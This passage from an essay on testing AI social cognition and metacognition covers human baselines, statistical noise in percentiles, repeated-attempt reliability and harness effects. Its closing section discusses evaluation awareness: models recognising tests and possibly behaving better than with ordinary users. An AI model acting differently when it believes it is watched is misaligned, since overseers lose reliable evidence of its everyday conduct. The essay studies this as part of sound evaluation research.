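The case is harder to make for metacognitive control. Suppose an assistant notices that its travel plan includes a cancelled train but books the ticket anyway. This could be a failure to act on what it noticed, or a failure of inhibition, an executive function that lets a system stop something it has begun. Testers could distinguish the two by telling the assistant, for an unrelated reason, to stop booking. If it stops easily when told to but not when it has found its own mistake, the problem is more likely metacognitive.

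To test theory of mind, testers could pair questions about beliefs with equally complicated questions about something else. For example, one question could involve a woman whose belief about where her keys are is out of date, and the other a map that shows the old route of a road that has since moved. Both require the system to keep an outdated representation separate from the present facts. If a system reliably solves the map problems but fails the belief problems, poor general reasoning probably doesn't explain the failures. If systems that fail one kind almost always fail the other, testers have less reason to score theory of mind separately.

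### Predicting results at work

ADeLe predicts answers to benchmark questions, which is much easier than predicting how well an assistant will handle a month of complaints. There does not yet seem to be good evidence that adding a model's social or metacognitive score to its other scores improves predictions of its results in real work.

Research on people suggests that any benefit will depend on the job. In a 2010 review of many studies, Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman found that tests of emotional ability added little overall to predictions of job performance based on intelligence and personality. The tests were more useful for jobs in which people have to manage their emotions, such as customer service. Similarly, a social score might help predict how well an AI system deals with a bereaved customer but not how well it sorts invoices.

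In a 2021 study, Ben Weidmann and David Deming randomly assigned each person to several teams and found that some people consistently made their teams do better than the members' individual skills predicted. These people scored higher on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, but they did not have higher IQs. The study is a useful model for research on AI because its design separates being good at a task from being good at working with others on it.

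Researchers could test AI systems in the same way. They would first give systems from many developers tests of reasoning, knowledge and memory, as well as social cognition and metacognition. They would then randomly assign the systems to people who needed help with real tasks, and check how well each task turned out. The test of the social score would be whether predictions improve when researchers add it to the other scores:

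result = b₀ + b₁ × reasoning + b₂ × knowledge + b₃ × memory + b₄ × social + b₅ × metacognition

The b values are weights that researchers estimate from some of the systems. Researchers should then use these weights to predict results for a developer whose systems were all left out of the estimation, because predicting results for a new version of a familiar model is too easy. If social ability is distinct and useful, b₄ should be large for tasks that depend on understanding the customer and close to zero for sorting invoices. Metacognition should matter most for results such as how many wrong answers reach the customer and how often the system correctly asks a person for help.

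There are few independent developers, so even this study might leave a lot of uncertainty. Researchers could also take two copies of one model and train only one to judge its own answers better. If the trained copy's reasoning and knowledge scores stayed the same and fewer of its mistakes reached customers, that would be strong evidence that the metacognition score measures something useful that the other scores miss. If it did better on the metacognition test but made just as many uncaught mistakes at work, a company would have little reason to consult that score when choosing a system for the job.

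## Human baselines, test set-up and models that recognise a test

An AI system's percentile depends on the people in the human sample as well as on the system. A system that outperforms 60% of graduates on a written test of social cognition might outperform 70% of all adults, simply because graduates tend to read better than other adults.

### Who is in the sample

Burnell and colleagues want to compare systems with adults because many real situations need knowledge and skills that people develop fully only in adulthood, usually through schooling. For the same reason, they require the adults to have an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. This requirement makes good sense for reasoning or mathematics but less for social cognition. A woman who left school at fifteen and has run a market stall for thirty years may understand customers better than most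 graduates do. They also don't specify which country or countries the sample should represent.

Actual human baselines are often tiny. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test with tasks such as counting tangled loops, compared six models with three people. The people scored 97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1% on its 85 questions, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. The gap is large enough to show, even with three people, that the models did far worse than people usually do. But three people are too few for a useful percentile, because a system can only outperform none, one, two or all of them.

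If a system is exactly at the median of all adults, a random sample of 100 people will usually place it between the 40th and 60th percentiles. A sample of 1,000 narrows this to between the 47th and 53rd. Performance near the top of the human range is harder to measure. If one adult in 100 would outperform a system, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 100 contains no such person, in which case the system will seem to outperform everyone. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

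Easy questions can also distort how a system ranks against people. Strachan and colleagues found that people score close to 100% on false-belief stories. If 60% of a sample gets full marks, a system that also gets full marks outperforms only 40% of the sample. This puts it below the median on the measure that Burnell and colleagues propose, although nobody did better. A single mistake could drop it close to the bottom. Counting each tie as half a win would put the perfect system at the 70th percentile, but adding harder questions on which people's scores differ would be better.

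### When culture changes the right answer

Questions about social norms may not have one right answer. For example, when a host offers a second helping to a guest who is full, it is polite in some places to accept a little and in others to decline.

If a sample has 600 people from a country where 90% would accept and 400 from a country where 20% would, 62% of the sample would accept, so a tester who goes by the majority will mark accepting as right. On questions like this, people from the first country will average 90% and people from the second 20%, although most people in both countries know their own customs. A system that had learned only the first country's customs would get full marks.

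Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued in 2010 that psychologists had drawn general conclusions about people mostly from samples in Western, educated and rich societies. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that GPT models' answers to psychological tests were most like those of people in such societies. A human baseline from the same societies could therefore make a model look more socially able than a worldwide baseline would.

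Naming the country in the question settles which answer is right, but it turns the question into a test of knowledge. A model that has read about table manners in fifty countries would outperform people who know one country's manners thoroughly. Burnell and colleagues count social and cultural knowledge as part of memory, so this would further blur the line between memory and social cognition.

It would be fairer to ask people only about the place where they live, ask the system about all the places, and compare its answers with those of local people in each. A system might then score at the 70th percentile in Canada and the 15th in Indonesia. This demands more of the system than of any one person, since most people only have to get along in one or two cultures. But a company that sells an assistant in both countries needs both results, and an average would hide the low score in Indonesia.

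### How noise affects a percentile

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, and people's scores on the same test follow a bell curve with a median of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The system seems to be exactly at the human median. But another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary, is

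√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points

The 95% interval is about twice this in each direction, so it runs from 72% to 88%. To turn these scores into percentiles, the tester calculates

percentile = Φ((score − 80) / 10)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The result is a range from the 22nd to the 78th percentile. The system could be worse than three quarters of people or better than three quarters of them.

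| Independent questions | 95% interval for the score | Percentile range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% to 96% | 6th to 94th |
| 100 | 72% to 88% | 22nd to 78th |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 35th to 65th |
| 3,900 | 79% to 81% | 45th to 55th |

These ranges hold only if the questions are independent. A tester might write 25 stories and ask about four versions of each. In the extreme case, a system gets all four versions of each story right or all four wrong, and the 100 questions are no more informative than 25.

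Noise is a particular problem for a profile of ten faculties, because a system that is below the median on even one counts as having a significant weakness. Suppose a system's true position is the 60th percentile on all ten, and each test has 100 questions like those in the example. On any one faculty, it has about a 25% chance of scoring below the human median by bad luck. If the errors are independent, it has about a 95% chance of doing so on at least one faculty. With 400 questions per faculty, that chance is still about 60%. A tester who sees a single weak result for social cognition or metacognition should therefore repeat that test with new questions before concluding that the weakness is real.

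Human scores are noisy too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers gave 70 people a set of everyday reasoning questions and later repeated the ones each person had got wrong. People's first and second answers were moderately consistent, though this varied by question type, so some of the errors were stable and others were probably slips. The researchers didn't repeat the questions people got right, so the result doesn't show how many right answers were lucky guesses.

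Slips and lucky guesses spread out human scores, so an unusually good system ranks closer to the middle than it should. Suppose people's true ability averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and a system would get 90% right in the long run. Its true rank is about the 87th percentile. On a test with only 20 questions, chance adds enough variation to people's scores that a score of 90% would put the system a little below the 80th percentile.

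### Getting the same question right every time

Testers can also ask a system the same question repeatedly, which they rarely do with people. This can distinguish systems with the same average score. In the table, one model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, while the other has an 80% chance of getting each question right.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in four attempts | Right on all four attempts |
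|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on the same 80 questions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% chance on every question | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

A user can learn which questions to bring to the first model. The second model could answer almost anything, but a user can't rely on it for any particular question.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November, tested 18 models for this kind of reliability. Its 544 prompts are meant to be easy for people. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related tasks, and the main score is the share of families in which a model gets all four tasks right every time across repeated attempts.

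The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but they passed an average of 85.8% of families on the strict score. They solved every family on the lenient score, which requires only one success in four attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

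The strict score is hard to interpret because a few scattered mistakes can lower it sharply. If each family involves four attempts at each of four prompts, a model has to give 16 right answers to pass. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass only 61% of families. The top models passed many more families than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. A person who was right 99% of the time, also with random mistakes, would pass 85% of families, about the same as these models. People should take the test under the same strict scoring before anyone concludes that they are more reliable than the models.

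The benchmark also overstates how often models fail at simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and they kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it selects questions that models are unusually likely to get wrong.

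The benchmark also reveals little about social cognition or metacognition. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudging positions, directions or paths in pictures accounted for 31% of wrong answers and miscounting objects for 23%. The scoring method would still suit both abilities. An assistant that notices a user's distress in three conversations out of four has some social ability but isn't reliable enough for a crisis line. Kosinski required 16 right answers per false-belief task, but these covered variations of a story, not repeated attempts.

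### Testing a model or a whole system

Kelly and colleagues used only single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness. The DeepMind framework, which shares several authors with their study, recommends testing the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose how a system works. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has distinct but interconnected parts.

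They accept that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the score reflects its ability to search, not its memory. Tools and harnesses cause the same problem in tests of metacognition. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the harness passes every answer to a second model, which catches 15 of the 20 mistakes. The system monitors errors well, but the first model may be unable to tell which of its answers are doubtful. A harness that stores a list of the model's past failures could also supply the self-knowledge that a test is meant to measure.

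Social tests have the same weakness. A harness could record who was in the room when each remark was made, and the model could then look up what someone knows instead of working it out. Harnesses can change scores greatly. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, and ARC Prize reports that the higher score also cost less to obtain ($19,000 against $26,000).

Which of these to test depends on the purpose. A hospital choosing an assistant should test the whole system, because a mistake that the harness catches won't reach a patient. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model judges itself better than the old one should test both in the same minimal harness. Testers can also replace the reviewing model with the original one. If the system still catches as many mistakes, the original model can find its own errors when asked. If it catches far fewer,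 the system was relying mostly on the separate reviewer to find them.

Burnell and colleagues say that people in the baseline should at least have the same tools as the system. If the harness keeps notes, testers could give people a notepad. If it prompts the model to check every answer, testers could give people the same instruction and time to follow it. A system with a separate reviewing model is harder to match, and the closest equivalent may be two people working together.

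Small differences in procedure also matter. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, people read each question before pressing a key to see the possible answers. Answer options seemed to distract two of the reasoning models Gong and colleagues tested. A model that sees the question and options together may therefore face a distraction that people in such an experiment don't face until they have read the question.

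Some differences in test set-up are unavoidable, because a language model receives text directly, whereas a person has to see, hear or feel the words. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They would measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware. In conversation, however, timing is part of the skill, and a tactful reply after a minute's silence may be worse than an immediate plain one.

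### The competition for new tests

When Burnell and colleagues announced their framework on 17 March 2026, they also launched a Kaggle competition for tests of the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had until 16 April. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. The announcement offered entrants a platform for running their tests on leading models, but no comparable pool of people to take them.

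GAUGE, a test of metacognition by Arjun Thilak R. and Ramkumar M. V., was one of the four overall winners. It checks how accurately a model assesses its own confidence, whether the model behaves differently when it is uncertain, and whether its confidence and decisions are connected. The two researchers gave eight models from four families questions on mathematics, logic and facts, in three stages. According to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from their employer, Eros Innovation, a model may express uncertainty accurately and still act with unjustified confidence. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using penalties for wrong answers. The press release gives no scores, so it adds little evidence about how common the problem is.

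Another entry, by zxsimon and a partner, won a prize for executive functions, but one of its results is a clear example of monitoring without control. In a simple farming game, the player can gather resources each day or spend several days building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. A Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this "was a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. A test that measured only whether the model noticed its mistake would have scored this as a success.

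The games in this entry were expensive to run because models wrote long passages of reasoning on every turn, and a game could last 20 turns or more. To save money, zxsimon had the farming game award a win as soon as a model switched to the right strategy, since models that switched almost always went on to win. The human comparison was five people, who all found a related set of battle games trivial. zxsimon acknowledges that the games don't closely resemble real work or test whether results hold up across many different prompts.

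### Recognising a test

While working on the games, zxsimon wondered whether models that played badly were really trying. A model's score depends partly on how well the instructions bring out its ability, so zxsimon would ideally give models many versions of the instructions and report a range. But better instructions don't help with evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently than it would with ordinary users.

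Test recognition matters for tests of any ability, but especially for tests of social cognition and metacognition, because these abilities can help a model recognise a test. Suppose a message describes a woman who leaves her keys on a hook and asks where she will look for them. A model with good theory of mind may infer that the writer has no practical reason to ask and already knows the answer. A model with good self-knowledge may take into account that developers test models like it and that real users rarely send such messages. As models improve in these abilities, their behaviour on tests of them may become less representative of their behaviour in ordinary use.

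A model can also recognise a test in a simpler way, by its format. Questions with options labelled A to D look like tests, and a model could learn that from its training text without knowing anything about itself or the person asking. Spotting tests is therefore weak evidence of metacognition or social cognition.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, covering both tests and real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. Models were also far better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

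The direct question put to these models may itself have made them think of tests. In 2025, Anthropic measured something closer to spontaneous recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. This figure could easily understate recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Both figures describe models from 2025, and the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

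Recognising a test probably distorts measures of what a model can do less than measures of what it tends to do. If a model performs better on a false-belief story because it recognises a test, the score may still be a fair measure of its best performance. But a test of whether an assistant admits its mistakes or notices that a user is frightened will give misleading results if the model behaves better than usual because it recognises the test.

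People in a human baseline also know they are in a study, and they may be more patient and honest than usual. Comparing a system with a person may therefore be fair even when neither result predicts everyday behaviour. To predict everyday behaviour, testers need evidence from ordinary use, such as conversations users have agreed to share. They can then check whether a system does as well in ordinary use as in the test.

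A model can also mistake real use for a test. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model flags 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations as tests. More than 99% of the conversations it flags will be real. If it then treats a widow's message about her electricity bill as an invented exercise, it has misjudged both her situation and how reliable its suspicion is.
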